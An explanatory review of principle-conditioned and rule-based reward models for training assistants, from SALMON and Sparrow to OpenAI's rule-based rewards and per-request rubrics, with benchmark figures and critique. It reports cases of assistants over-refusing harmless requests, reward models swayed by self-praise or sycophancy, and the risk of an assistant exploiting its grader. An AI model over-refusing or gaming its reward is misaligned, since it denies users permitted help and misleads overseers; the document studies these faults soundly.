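| SALMON with the added prohibitions | 69.8% | 66.9% | 89.8% |
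| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4% | 44.2% | 20.0% |

Under helpfulness principles, the praise led the reward model to choose the worse answer more than 80% of the time. With the added prohibitions, it chose the better answer 89.8% of the time. Its accuracy on pairs without praise fell slightly, from 72.1% to 69.8%.

Before SALMON, however, the reward model was less vulnerable. It had learned only from existing preference data, most of it from people, and was right on 56.3% of the pairs with self-praise. Training on principles made it far more vulnerable to the praise, and the added sentence corrected this weakness. SALMON's own labels probably caused the increased vulnerability, because the model that supplied them was right on only 20.0% of these pairs.

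The 89.8% is also higher than the 69.8% for the same pairs without praise. A reward model that ignored the praise would have scored about the same on both. This one penalised it, and because only the worse answers contained praise, the penalty helped it choose the better ones. Penalising self-praise is useful in training, but the test used a single fixed passage, so it doesn't show whether the principle also works against subtler self-praise.

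The approach depends on someone noticing each habit and describing it. The researchers found all three habits by inspecting the assistant's answers. They suggest that a language model could eventually write such descriptions by summarising patterns in the answers.

### What reinforcement learning added to Dromedary-2

On MT-Bench, the results in 2023 were as follows.

| Model | First part | Second part | Overall |
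|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 6.34 | 6.91 |
| Dromedary-2 after reinforcement learning | 7.77 | 6.96 | 7.37 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | 7.04 | 6.73 | 6.88 |
| ChatGPT | 8.08 | 7.81 | 7.94 |

Dromedary-2 already matched LLaMA-2-Chat after Self-Align, before it was trained with the principle-conditioned reward model. That training, the SALMON stage, raised its score by 0.46 points, with a larger gain on follow-up questions than on opening ones.

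The two models ranked in the opposite order on AlpacaEval, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge. It measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, across 805 requests. Dromedary-2 won 88.32% of these comparisons and LLaMA-2-Chat won 92.66%. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work, so we don't know which model people would have preferred.

The improvement in truthfulness is more convincing than the first Dromedary's. On TruthfulQA, reinforcement learning raised the share of truthful answers from 0.89 to 0.98 and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 0.75 to 0.84. Both rose by nine points, so the gain didn't come from less informative answers, whereas most of the first Dromedary's gain did.

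The researchers picked some samples to compare Dromedary-2 before and after reinforcement learning. In one, a number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, and the model has to find the remainder when twice that number is divided by 4. The earlier version set up the problem correctly but gave the impossible remainder 8, while the later version correctly answered 0. When asked to speak as Elon Musk about going to Mars, the earlier version replied that it couldn't fully imitate a real person. The later version accepted the role, although its answer reads like an essay with numbered headings.

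An explanation of quantum superposition grew from two paragraphs to an introduction, four numbered points and a summary. One of the 14 principles prescribes roughly this structure for analytical answers, but the reinforcement learning stage also rewarded length directly.

### The claim of full control

Sun and colleagues write that by adjusting the principles they "gain full control over the preferences" of the reward model and so influence the assistant. The reward model's accuracy gives this some support. Changing only the principles, from helpfulness to harmlessness, while keeping the same weights raised its accuracy on the harmlessness pairs from 64.1% to 71.2% and lowered it on the helpfulness pairs from 72.1% to 59.2%.

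Most of that difference comes from lower accuracy on the quality that the principles left out. The reward model without principles was right on 71.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 70.3% of the harmlessness pairs. Choosing the matching principles raised these figures by less than one percentage point. The conditioned model was not clearly better on these tests for a developer who wants both qualities at once.

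The effect on assistants was even smaller. The table adds a list about honesty and the remaining test categories to the earlier results for LLaMA-2-70B trained on separate lists of principles.

| Test category | Base model | Helpfulness principles | Harmlessness principles | Honesty principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Helpful | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
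| Honest | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Overall | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Each category had about 50 questions, so the harmlessness principles raised the harmlessness score by the equivalent of about one question and lowered the helpfulness score by about two. The largest changes were in the "other" category, which none of the lists addressed. Both the helpfulness and the harmlessness principles lowered the score there by 0.11.

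Training lasted only 20 to 50 update steps, and the base model already scored highly, which left little room for improvement on the test. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-Chat still reached 0.95 on harmlessness. Sun and colleagues suggest that their model scored lower partly because its training requests came from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. A principle about harm has little influence if few of the training requests could lead to harm. The developer's choice of requests therefore also shapes the model's behavior, and that choice isn't written in the principles.

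The SALMON paper also claims that custom principles reduce over-refusal. Its evidence comes from applying SALMON, without the safety principles, to LLaMA-2-Chat, which often refused harmless requests. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95, but MT-Bench measures general quality. The paper doesn't report how often the model refused before and after, so the result doesn't establish the claim.

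A principle can also have effects that its writers would not want. When the researchers asked for a review of a symphony concert, the reward model with helpfulness principles selected a review from 64 candidate answers. With honesty principles, it selected a plan for writing a review that begins with attending the concert. The plan avoids inventing a performance but leaves the user without a review.

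The strongest evidence against full control is in the reward itself, which included two terms that no principle could change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y,c) + b_{\text{length}} + b_{\text{language}} - \beta\, d(x,y)\,\big]$$

For general questions, the length bonus was five times the answer's length divided by the 1,024-token maximum, so an extra 300 tokens added about 1.5 points. If the reward model's scores kept the scale of the Bradley-Terry loss, an answer with a 1.5-point lead would have an 81% chance of being preferred. For reasoning questions, the researchers changed the factor from five to minus two, which slightly penalized long answers.

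Sun and colleagues justify the length bonus by noting that users and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer answers. GPT-4, which graded MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, is such an assistant, so some of Dromedary-2's gain may have come from length. Conciseness was one of the ten labelling principles but not one of the 14 used in reinforcement learning, so none of those 14 counteracted the bonus. The researchers don't report a training run without the bonus, which would have separated its effect from that of the principles.

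The language bonus is even harder to reconcile with full control, because a principle can only help if the model applying it can tell which answer satisfies it. Both lists included a principle about answering in the user's language, yet weak assistants sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. The researchers therefore added a reward whenever a language-detection program found that the answer was in the same language as the request. They explain that their judge, which was not trained on human feedback, sometimes failed to recognise the more helpful answer.

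### Tests with unseen principles

The list of principles used for reinforcement learning included some that SALMON's reward model had not seen in training, but Sun and colleagues didn't systematically test how well it applied them. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out this gap and adds that the reward model's weights and training data were not available, so other researchers couldn't easily run such a test.

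Yu and colleagues, at Peking University, WeChat AI and other institutions, built a test, called RABench, and a reward model. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, 150 for training and 50 for testing. For RABench, ten language models answered each request with a given principle to follow. Four strong models scored and ranked the answers, and an algorithm looked for an order that most of the four models supported. Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both considered valid.

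The new reward model has eight billion parameters. It receives a principle, a request and several answers, then writes out its reasoning and scores each answer. Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several outputs for the same input and reinforces the better ones. The table shows how often each model ranked a pair of answers correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on RABench |
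|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| FsfairX, a conventional reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model that RewardAnything started from | 71.3% |
| Same training and test with the principles removed | 67.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Removing the principles lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 67.4%, which is good evidence that the reward model used them. Without them, it still ranked about two thirds of the pairs correctly, probably because some answers are better than others regardless of the principle. The 81.9% is therefore more usefully compared with about 70% than with the 50% expected from guessing.

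Yu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as similar to SALMON's approach, and the fine-tuned model did worse than the untrained one. The resemblance is loose, because SALMON's reward model learned from pairs of responses and returned a single number, whereas the fine-tuned model learned to imitate written evaluations. The figures don't show how SALMON itself would have scored.

The 50 test principles were new to the reward model, but they came from the same collection as the 150 training principles and covered the same five areas. In a case study, the researchers also tested a single long principle from outside the collection. Under this principle, a model should refuse harmful requests, refuse fewer safe ones, and use a gentle tone and offer alternatives when it has to refuse. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 requests with this principle as the only standard. They report that the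 model wrongly refused slightly fewer requests on XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, and still refused unsafe requests at a high rate. This is closer to the kind of test needed to check SALMON's claim about over-refusal.

Yu and colleagues also varied the wording of principles and found that clear priorities and structured rules generally gave better results. SALMON's principles had neither, because its program drew them separately and did not rank them by importance for the reward model.

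Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA took the principles for *RLBFF* from human feedback. They started with paragraphs in which more than 7,000 annotators had explained what was good or bad about an answer. A language model turned these comments into short criteria, each marked yes or no, such as whether the answer is clear. The researchers kept a criterion only if all the annotators of that answer had made a similar point. This reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 33,000, of which 1,414 were distinct and more than half were a single word.

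Their reward model receives a request, one answer and one principle. The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". This is similar to the gap used in SALMON's labelling, but it is calculated for one answer at a time. They compared the model with a conventional reward model trained on the same requests and answers. On PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs that people labelled under particular principles, the principle-conditioned model was right 91.6% of the time and the conventional one 89.5%.

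That difference is about ten pairs. It was largest for the principle about repetition (100% against 89.7%), while the conventional model did slightly better on accuracy. The better answer under one principle is usually better in general, so this kind of test can't easily show whether a model is following the principle or recognising quality. Pairs whose correct order reverses when the principle changes would show this better.

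The principle mattered more on RM-Bench, which includes hard pairs where a wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the correct one. On these pairs, Wang and colleagues report 80.5% for the principle-conditioned model and 64.2% for the conventional one. The conventional model did better on the easy pairs, scoring 89.2% to the other's 85.5%. The gain on the hard pairs resembles SALMON's correction for self-praise, since naming the quality that matters reduces the effect of a misleading feature. The researchers also helped the model by choosing a suitable principle for each part of the benchmark. When they used accuracy as the principle throughout, its overall score fell from 83.6% to 81.9%, still above the conventional model's 78.5%.

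To train an assistant, NVIDIA paired each request with the criterion that annotators had raised about answers to it. Sun and colleagues had acknowledged that principles drawn at random often don't suit the request, and this pairing addresses that limitation. NVIDIA's training raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests, from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the conventional reward model raised it to 47.5. However, the principles may not explain the whole difference, because Wang and colleagues used a version of their reward model that reasons before it answers, and the conventional one doesn't.

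### Reward models that write their own principles

Another way to match principles to requests is to have the reward model write them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this at the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Their reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, receives a request and one or more answers. It writes principles for judging those answers, then critiques each answer against them and scores it from 1 to 10.

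In an early experiment, writing its own principles did not make GPT-4o more accurate on a set of difficult chat comparisons. It was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with them. When the researchers kept only principles that had led to the correct verdict, accuracy rose to 77.8%. For Gemma-2-27B, a smaller model from Google, the three figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. The filtered results are partly circular, because the researchers used the known answers to select the principles, but they do suggest that the choice of principle affects the verdict.

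Liu and colleagues then trained Gemma-2-27B to write useful principles. They first fine-tuned it on examples that had led to correct verdicts, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for identifying the best answer and −1 otherwise. They did not reward the principles separately, so the principles only had to help the model reach the right verdict.

The resulting model averaged 69.9 across several benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for a version that didn't generate principles. Because the model can write different principles each time, the researchers also sampled 32 evaluations and added up the scores, which raised the average to 71.0. Using another model to filter out poor evaluations raised it to 72.8, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o.

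People can read these principles, but nobody writes them before training begins. The standard behind them comes from the preference data that determined which verdicts were correct, so a developer can't change it by editing a list. Wang and colleagues raise this objection, noting that users can't specify or substitute their own criteria. DeepSeek's method explains individual scores better than a conventional reward model does, but it gives up the control through written principles that Sun and colleagues designed their reward model to provide.

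A model's judgements can also get worse when it writes its own standards. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a four-billion-parameter judge model scored 56.49 on the benchmark RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 51.33 with one it had written. *C2* (2026) describes a reward model trained with one helpful and one misleading rubric for each example. SALMON's negated principles taught its reward model to follow whatever text it received, while training with misleading rubrics would presumably teach a model that the text can be wrong. A developer who wants to change the standard by editing the text needs a model that follows it, but such a model has no protection against a poorly written principle.

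### Adjusting weights instead of sentences

SALMON's developers could add or remove a principle but couldn't set its weight. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave each criterion a numerical weight in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 narrowly defined criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward was a weighted sum of an answer's scores on these criteria, with initial weights estimated from a model's own rankings. For each request, they selected the candidate answer with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it.

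They tested this on three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. Raising the reward for fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, the same conflict as in SALMON's experiments with separate lists. Other qualities were easier to change independently. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean, even on topics left out of training, with little effect on harmfulness.

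Gaebler and colleagues also found that their initial weights rewarded sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated opinion. Penalising it made the trained models much less sensitive to such opinions. The penalty corrects a fault in the reward numerically, as SALMON's sentence against self-praise does in words. Gaebler and colleagues could find their fault by inspecting the weights, whereas Sun and colleagues found theirs in the assistant's answers.

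All of these methods still train the assistant without showing it the principles, so it keeps the standard that applied during training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) gives the assistant itself a constitution when it answers. The assistant writes a draft, checks it against each principle and revises it. During training, each request comes with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so that the assistant learns to apply constitutions it has not seen. A developer could then change the principles without running reinforcement learning again.

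## Turning rules into a reward score (OpenAI's rule-based rewards)

SALMON's reward model takes the principles as input but returns a single score, so a developer can't see how much each principle contributed to it. With OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a model checks each rule separately and a formula combines the results. OpenAI first described this method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023 with a system card on the model's risks.

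### The classifier that graded GPT-4

After RLHF, GPT-4 still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and it sometimes refused harmless requests. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version declined on the grounds that it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". OpenAI attributed such faults partly to labelling instructions that were not specific enough.

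Its remedy was what it called rule-based reward models. They were not separately trained reward models. Each was GPT-4 itself, working from a prompt that told it how to classify an answer. The classifier received the answer, a rubric written by people and, optionally, the user's request. In OpenAI's simplified example, the rubric has four classes:

- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, such as an evasive or rambling one
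- an answer containing disallowed content
- a safe answer that is not a refusal

The reward depended on the request as well as the response's class. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests for harmful content and for not refusing requests it knew were safe. To find the line between harmful and safe requests, OpenAI had its models rewrite disallowed requests into very similar ones that asked for nothing disallowed, then used the classifiers to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them.

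The system card includes extracts from a longer rubric, with 18 options lettered A to R. The classifier first checks whether the answer is a refusal, whether it gives reasons and whether it contains harmful content. Option A is for answers that contain only an apology starting with "I" and a statement of inability to comply, without giving reasons, using the word "we", or mentioning safety, laws or policies. Several other options concern extremism, so this rubric was presumably for one category of content. OpenAI says it wrote several rubrics. Even this literal wording left the classifier some room for interpretation. In the printed example, it describes "My apologies, but I'm unable to assist with that" as a simple refusal, although the apology starts with "My".

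OpenAI published little else about the method. It mentions rewriting some of the reward model's conflicting training data and computing "optimal" weights for the classifiers, but doesn't give the formula, the weights or the number of rubrics. The results cover all the safety measures together, including extra training data and advice from more than 50 outside experts, so they don't show how much the rules contributed. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and its responses to sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often.

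### Sparrow's rules and human labels

DeepMind had tried a similar division into rules six months earlier, with human judges. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters that could search the web. DeepMind wrote 23 short rules for it, including bans on threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings. A rater received one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then judged whether the chatbot had.

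The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that takes a conversation and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke the rule. This model took a written rule as input a year before SALMON did. During reinforcement learning, the total reward combined a human preference score with the average score across the rules. Averaging gives every rule the same weight, so a threat lowers the reward no more than a claim to have feelings does.

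Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations where raters tried to make it do so. Glaese and colleagues also tested whether separate rules worked better than a single rule against harmful statements. Raters agreed more about the specific rules (0.53) than about the general one (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained to apply the specific rules also detected violations better than a general harm classifier trained on the same data, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.77 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

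When raters looked for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a kind that none of the specific rules addressed. Training also didn't make Sparrow more resistant to breaking some rules, including those on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice. The researchers had collected fewer labels for these, partly to protect raters from distressing material. They also found that Sparrow's web searches often returned convincing support for bad answers on such topics.

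A model can label any number of distressing answers. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI kept the division into rules but replaced most of the human judgements with a model's. In Sparrow's case, the human judgements had covered more than 14,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* announced the method, and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI says it has used such rewards since GPT-4's launch, including for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

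### From a policy to yes-or-no statements

The method starts with a content policy, which sorts requests into nine categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category a response type: compliance, a brief hard refusal or a more sympathetic soft refusal. For example, the model should give a soft refusal to a user who expresses an intention to self-harm, but comply when asked for a story in which a character does so.

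An automatic classifier assigned the training requests to response types. Its choice matched the human label 90% of the time when it chose a hard refusal and 85% of the time when it chose compliance. The response type determines which rules apply, so if the classifier mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the formula rewards the assistant for refusing it.

Mu and colleagues then broke the behaviour policy down into 21 true-or-false statements about an answer, which they call propositions. Whether a proposition is desirable depends on the response type, as these examples show.

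| Statement about the answer | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Criticises the user's request or values | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Weight only |
| Apologises briefly | Required | Not used | Weight only |
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | Undesired | Required | Weight only |
| Refers to a policy, law or ethical code | Undesired | Undesired | Undesired |
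| Fully meets the request | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |

A statement marked "weight only" has no fixed status for that response type but can still raise or lower the reward. The list also corrects for the annotators who had favoured answers with a US hotline number. It includes providing no links or other resources among the desired properties of a soft refusal.

A model called the grader judges the propositions. For each one, it receives a prompt with the relevant policy and worked examples, and outputs "yes" or "no". The formula uses the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case counts for less than a clear one. OpenAI used an assistant trained only to be helpful as the grader because it identified disallowed content more precisely than one with safety training.

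A program also combines the propositions into five classes, which from best to worst are ideal, acceptable but imperfect in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. When the researchers set the weights by hand in a side experiment, they gave unacceptable and illogical answers the same value. The program multiplies the probabilities of each class's propositions, then rescales the five products so that they add up to one. Suppose, to simplify, that an ideal refusal needs only an apology, a statement of inability and no additional content. If the grader assigns these probabilities of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, the product for the ideal class is 0.72 before rescaling.

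### From statements to a reward

The probabilities of the propositions and the classes are the formula's features, 20 of them for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. If $\phi_i(x,y)$ is the value of feature $i$ for request $x$ and answer $y$, and $w_i$ is its weight, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained in the main experiments only on human comparisons of helpfulness. The sum is the rule-based reward. It is added directly during reinforcement learning, so no reward model has to learn the rules from examples first.

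The weights must be large enough to change the order of the answers when the ordinary reward model prefers the wrong one. To find them, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each training request. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone or an abrupt change of subject, and an answer with the disallowed content. The policy determines their order, so nobody has to rank them. The researchers then chose the weights that minimise a hinge loss over pairs of these answers:

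$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_l) - R(x,y_w)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the policy ranks higher and $y_l$ the one it ranks lower. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

In an example with invented numbers, a user requests malware. The ordinary reward model scores an answer containing the code at 2.0, because it looks helpful, and a clean refusal at 0.5. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Suppose the weights are 1.5 for the ideal class and −1.5 for the disallowed class, all other weights are zero, and the grader assigns each answer to its class with probability 1.

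| Answer | Ordinary reward | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| Answer with the code | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The refusal now leads by 1.5 points, so the expression 1 + 0.5 − 2.0 is negative and the loss is 0. Weights of 1.25 and −1.25 would have been enough to bring the loss to 0. The Bradley-Terry loss used for ordinary reward models would still be 0.20 at a lead of 1.5 and would keep falling as the lead grew. A hinge loss stops falling once the lead reaches one point, so the rules correct the order without overwhelming the ordinary reward, which still helps rank answers that follow the rules equally well.

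The fitting procedure finds weights that reproduce the policy's ranking as closely as possible, but their values depend on the example answers. A program had used the grader's propositions and other filters to check that each example had the intended faults, so a grader error could affect both the examples and the features that the weights apply to.

Mu and colleagues could test the reward before training an assistant with it, by counting how often a worse answer outscored the ideal one. They also report that the method works with other ordinary reward models. One of these had learned from human safety data to encourage too many refusals. When they added the rules to it, over-refusals fell by 16%. When they added them to a reward model based on outdated safety data, over-refusals fell by 10% and safety improved.

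### How accurate the grader has to be

The formula's accuracy depends on the grader's answers, which improved with the grader's size. The researchers compared four models as graders. The largest was about the size of GPT-4, and the other three took between 0.001% and 0.5% as much training computation. The last three columns show how often the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one when each model was the grader.

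| Grader | Average accuracy on propositions | Error, hard refusal | Error, soft refusal | Error, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.78% | 5.18% | 23.23% | 32.67% |
| Small | 68.05% | 0.85% | 3.54% | 17.33% |
| Medium | 74.84% | 0.57% | 1.01% | 5.43% |
| Large | 93.63% | 0.28% | 0.51% | 1.52% |

The smallest model did worse than chance on yes-or-no judgements. It judged insulting language correctly only 2% of the time, presumably because it answered "yes" for nearly every reply. Yet it rarely ranked the wrong reply first when the request called for a hard refusal. The fitted weights probably explain this, because fitting can give a useless feature little weight and reverse the effect of a misleading one.

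Accuracy on individual propositions did not rise steadily with model size. On whether a refusal contained additional content, the four models scored 92%, 8%, 10% and 89%. The largest model was least accurate, at 83%, on whether an answer fully meets the request. Of the 21 propositions, this is the closest to a general judgement of quality, since the grader has to decide whether the answer is complete and accurate. The largest model was more than 99% accurate on threats and insults, which are easier to recognise from the wording.

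When the researchers trained assistants with each grader, safety stayed about the same, but larger graders led to fewer over-refusals. A test with only harmful requests would therefore miss the additional over-refusals that smaller graders cause.

### Fewer refusals, slightly less safety

The main experiment compares three assistants of roughly GPT-4's size. The first was trained only for helpfulness. The second was also trained on human safety data, for which experienced annotators followed detailed instructions to rate four answers to each safety-related request from 1 to 7. The third was trained with rule-based rewards instead of the human safety data, and was also fine-tuned on the ideal answers generated for fitting the weights.

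Members of the research team then judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The last column is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the other two, which is high only if both are high.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

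The assistant trained on human data never gave disallowed content but refused about one safe request in seven. When a user asked for the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologised and declined, while the assistant trained with rules answered.

The percentages in the safety column are based on small counts. They are consistent with about 330 answers per assistant, which would mean 21 answers with disallowed content from the assistant without safety training and nine from the one trained with rules. Most of the requests were harmless, as evaluators labeled 283 as calling for compliance and only 70 as calling for a hard refusal. If all nine failures were responses to those 70, the assistant trained with rules failed on about one harmful request in eight.

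F1 also weights needless refusals and disallowed answers equally. The assistant with no safety training scored higher on F1 than the one trained on human safety data. A developer who considers giving instructions for a crime much worse than refusing a harmless question might still prefer the assistant trained on human data.

A larger test used 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each assistant answered each request five times, and three automatic checks measured how many answers were safe.

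| Check | No safety training | Human safety data | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's propositions | 69.34% | 99.82% | 96.03% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 73.70% | 98.99% | 95.90% |
| Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier | 85.67% | 98.76% | 95.19% |

The assistant trained on human data was safer by all three checks. According to the moderation model and Llama Guard 2, the assistant trained with rules gave unsafe answers about four times as often. But it refused fewer requests on XSTest, which consists of safe requests with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. It refused 0.5% of them, and the assistant trained on human data refused 4.5%. All three assistants scored about the same on tests of general ability.

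### Using the same statements to train and to test

Some of these tests use the same propositions that supplied the training signal. If the grader wrongly approves a certain kind of answer, training encourages such answers and the test counts them as successes.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but note that the requests used for testing did not appear in training. The tests also turn each proposition into a yes or no and ignore the fitted weights, so an assistant cannot do better on them by exploiting a fault in the weights. The researchers concede that errors may still be correlated, and they cite the grader's high accuracy, the external safety checks and the human evaluation as safeguards.

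The first two replies don't address the central problem, an error in the propositions themselves. The external checks are more convincing. If the assistant had learned to exploit the grader, the grader should have rated it much more favourably than an independent classifier would. On WildChat, the grader rated 96.03% of the assistant's answers safe, and the independent classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 95.19% safe. For the assistant without safety training, the grader rated far fewer answers safe than Llama Guard 2 did. This is reasonable evidence against large-scale exploitation on disallowed content, but not on tone, because Llama Guard 2 does not check refusal style.

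The human evaluation also has a weakness. The evaluators belonged to the team that developed the method, so they knew the policy well. They did not see the models' names, but in the published samples one assistant refuses with "Sorry, but I can't help you with that" and the other with "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request". Someone reading hundreds of answers could probably learn to tell them apart.

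### Repairing the human data

The comparison also depends on how good the human safety data was. The first assistant trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to gaps in the data. They had told annotators to collect varied answers, but had not specified how often the answers to a safe request should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe requests had a refusal marked as a bad answer. Across the data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones, so the reward model learned that refusing was good in general, even though the safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

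The researchers repaired the data by hand. For every safe request, they replaced one of the poorer answers with a refusal from a list of about 50, then retrained the reward model. The 84.70% figure comes from this repaired version.

"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" presents the episode as evidence for its method. The annotators' instructions contained the right standard, but part of it was lost when the instructions were turned into comparisons and then into a reward model. With rule-based rewards, an assistant that refuses a safe request during training loses points immediately, whether or not a dataset includes such a refusal.

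The explanation is plausible, but it also makes the human baseline seem a less fair measure of what human data can do. One repair had already cut the assistant's refusals of safe requests from 100% to about 15%, and a second might have reduced this further. The researchers also tuned the grader's prompts through several rounds of checking and correction. A firmer conclusion is that mistakes in the rules are easier to correct, because a better prompt applies to all the data at once, while a flaw in human labels may require new labels.

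### Tasks without checkable parts

This method suits refusals unusually well because a good refusal looks much the same whatever the user asked for, and its parts are easy to name. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay. A grader can check an essay for slang, but an essay could pass many such checks without making a coherent argument.

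OpenAI's researchers suggest using rules for what is easy to check and an ordinary reward model for the rest. They already did this for safe requests, where the rules discouraged refusals and the ordinary reward model scored the quality of the answer. Much of the standard for answering such requests is therefore unwritten and comes from the human preferences used to train the ordinary reward model.

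### Rubrics written for a single request

In 2025 researchers began to apply the same idea to tasks that have good and bad answers but no simple way to check them. They were extending reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems such as mathematics, where a program can confirm the result. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They used a separate rubric of seven to 20 criteria for each request, rather than one list of rules for all requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers.

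If $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. A mathematics problem with a single correct answer is a special case with only one criterion.

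The formula resembles Mu and colleagues' sum but doesn't guarantee that better answers score higher. Suppose a rubric for a medical question has two essential criteria, one important criterion, one optional criterion and one mistake to avoid, with weights totalling 3.9. An answer that misses one essential criterion scores 2.9 out of 3.9, or 0.74, and so does an answer that misses only the important and optional criteria. A doctor might consider the first answer dangerous and the second merely incomplete. OpenAI's procedure would have started from that ranking and fitted the weights to it.

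Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the fixed weights, which the researchers call potentially brittle. But it gives up some control, because the balance between criteria again depends on the judge's unwritten standards.

They used the judge's overall scores to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The table shows the results on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations.

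| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |

The fairest comparisons are between methods with the same information. Rubrics, which turn a standard into separate written criteria, raised the score from 23.9% to 32.0% without reference answers and from 31.7% to 35.9% with them. A model wrote criteria about as useful as people's. The paper also claims that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed scoring against a reference answer, but its figures for the two are 32.0% and 31.7%.

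In the larger experiments, with about 20,000 training requests in each field, rewards based on rubrics outperformed a judge's unaided score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The medical result has the same weakness as OpenAI's automatic tests, because GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the trained models. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is less doubtful because that test has fixed correct answers.

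Gunjal and colleagues found that a model did worse when they applied a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, to every request than when they used a separate rubric for each one. They explain that general criteria miss what a particular question requires. A medical answer may need to mention a specific drug interaction, which no general list would include. The result seems to count against constitutions, but less so against rules of conduct, because whether a refusal is judgemental doesn't depend on medical facts. OpenAI's fixed list of propositions worked well for assessing this kind of conduct.

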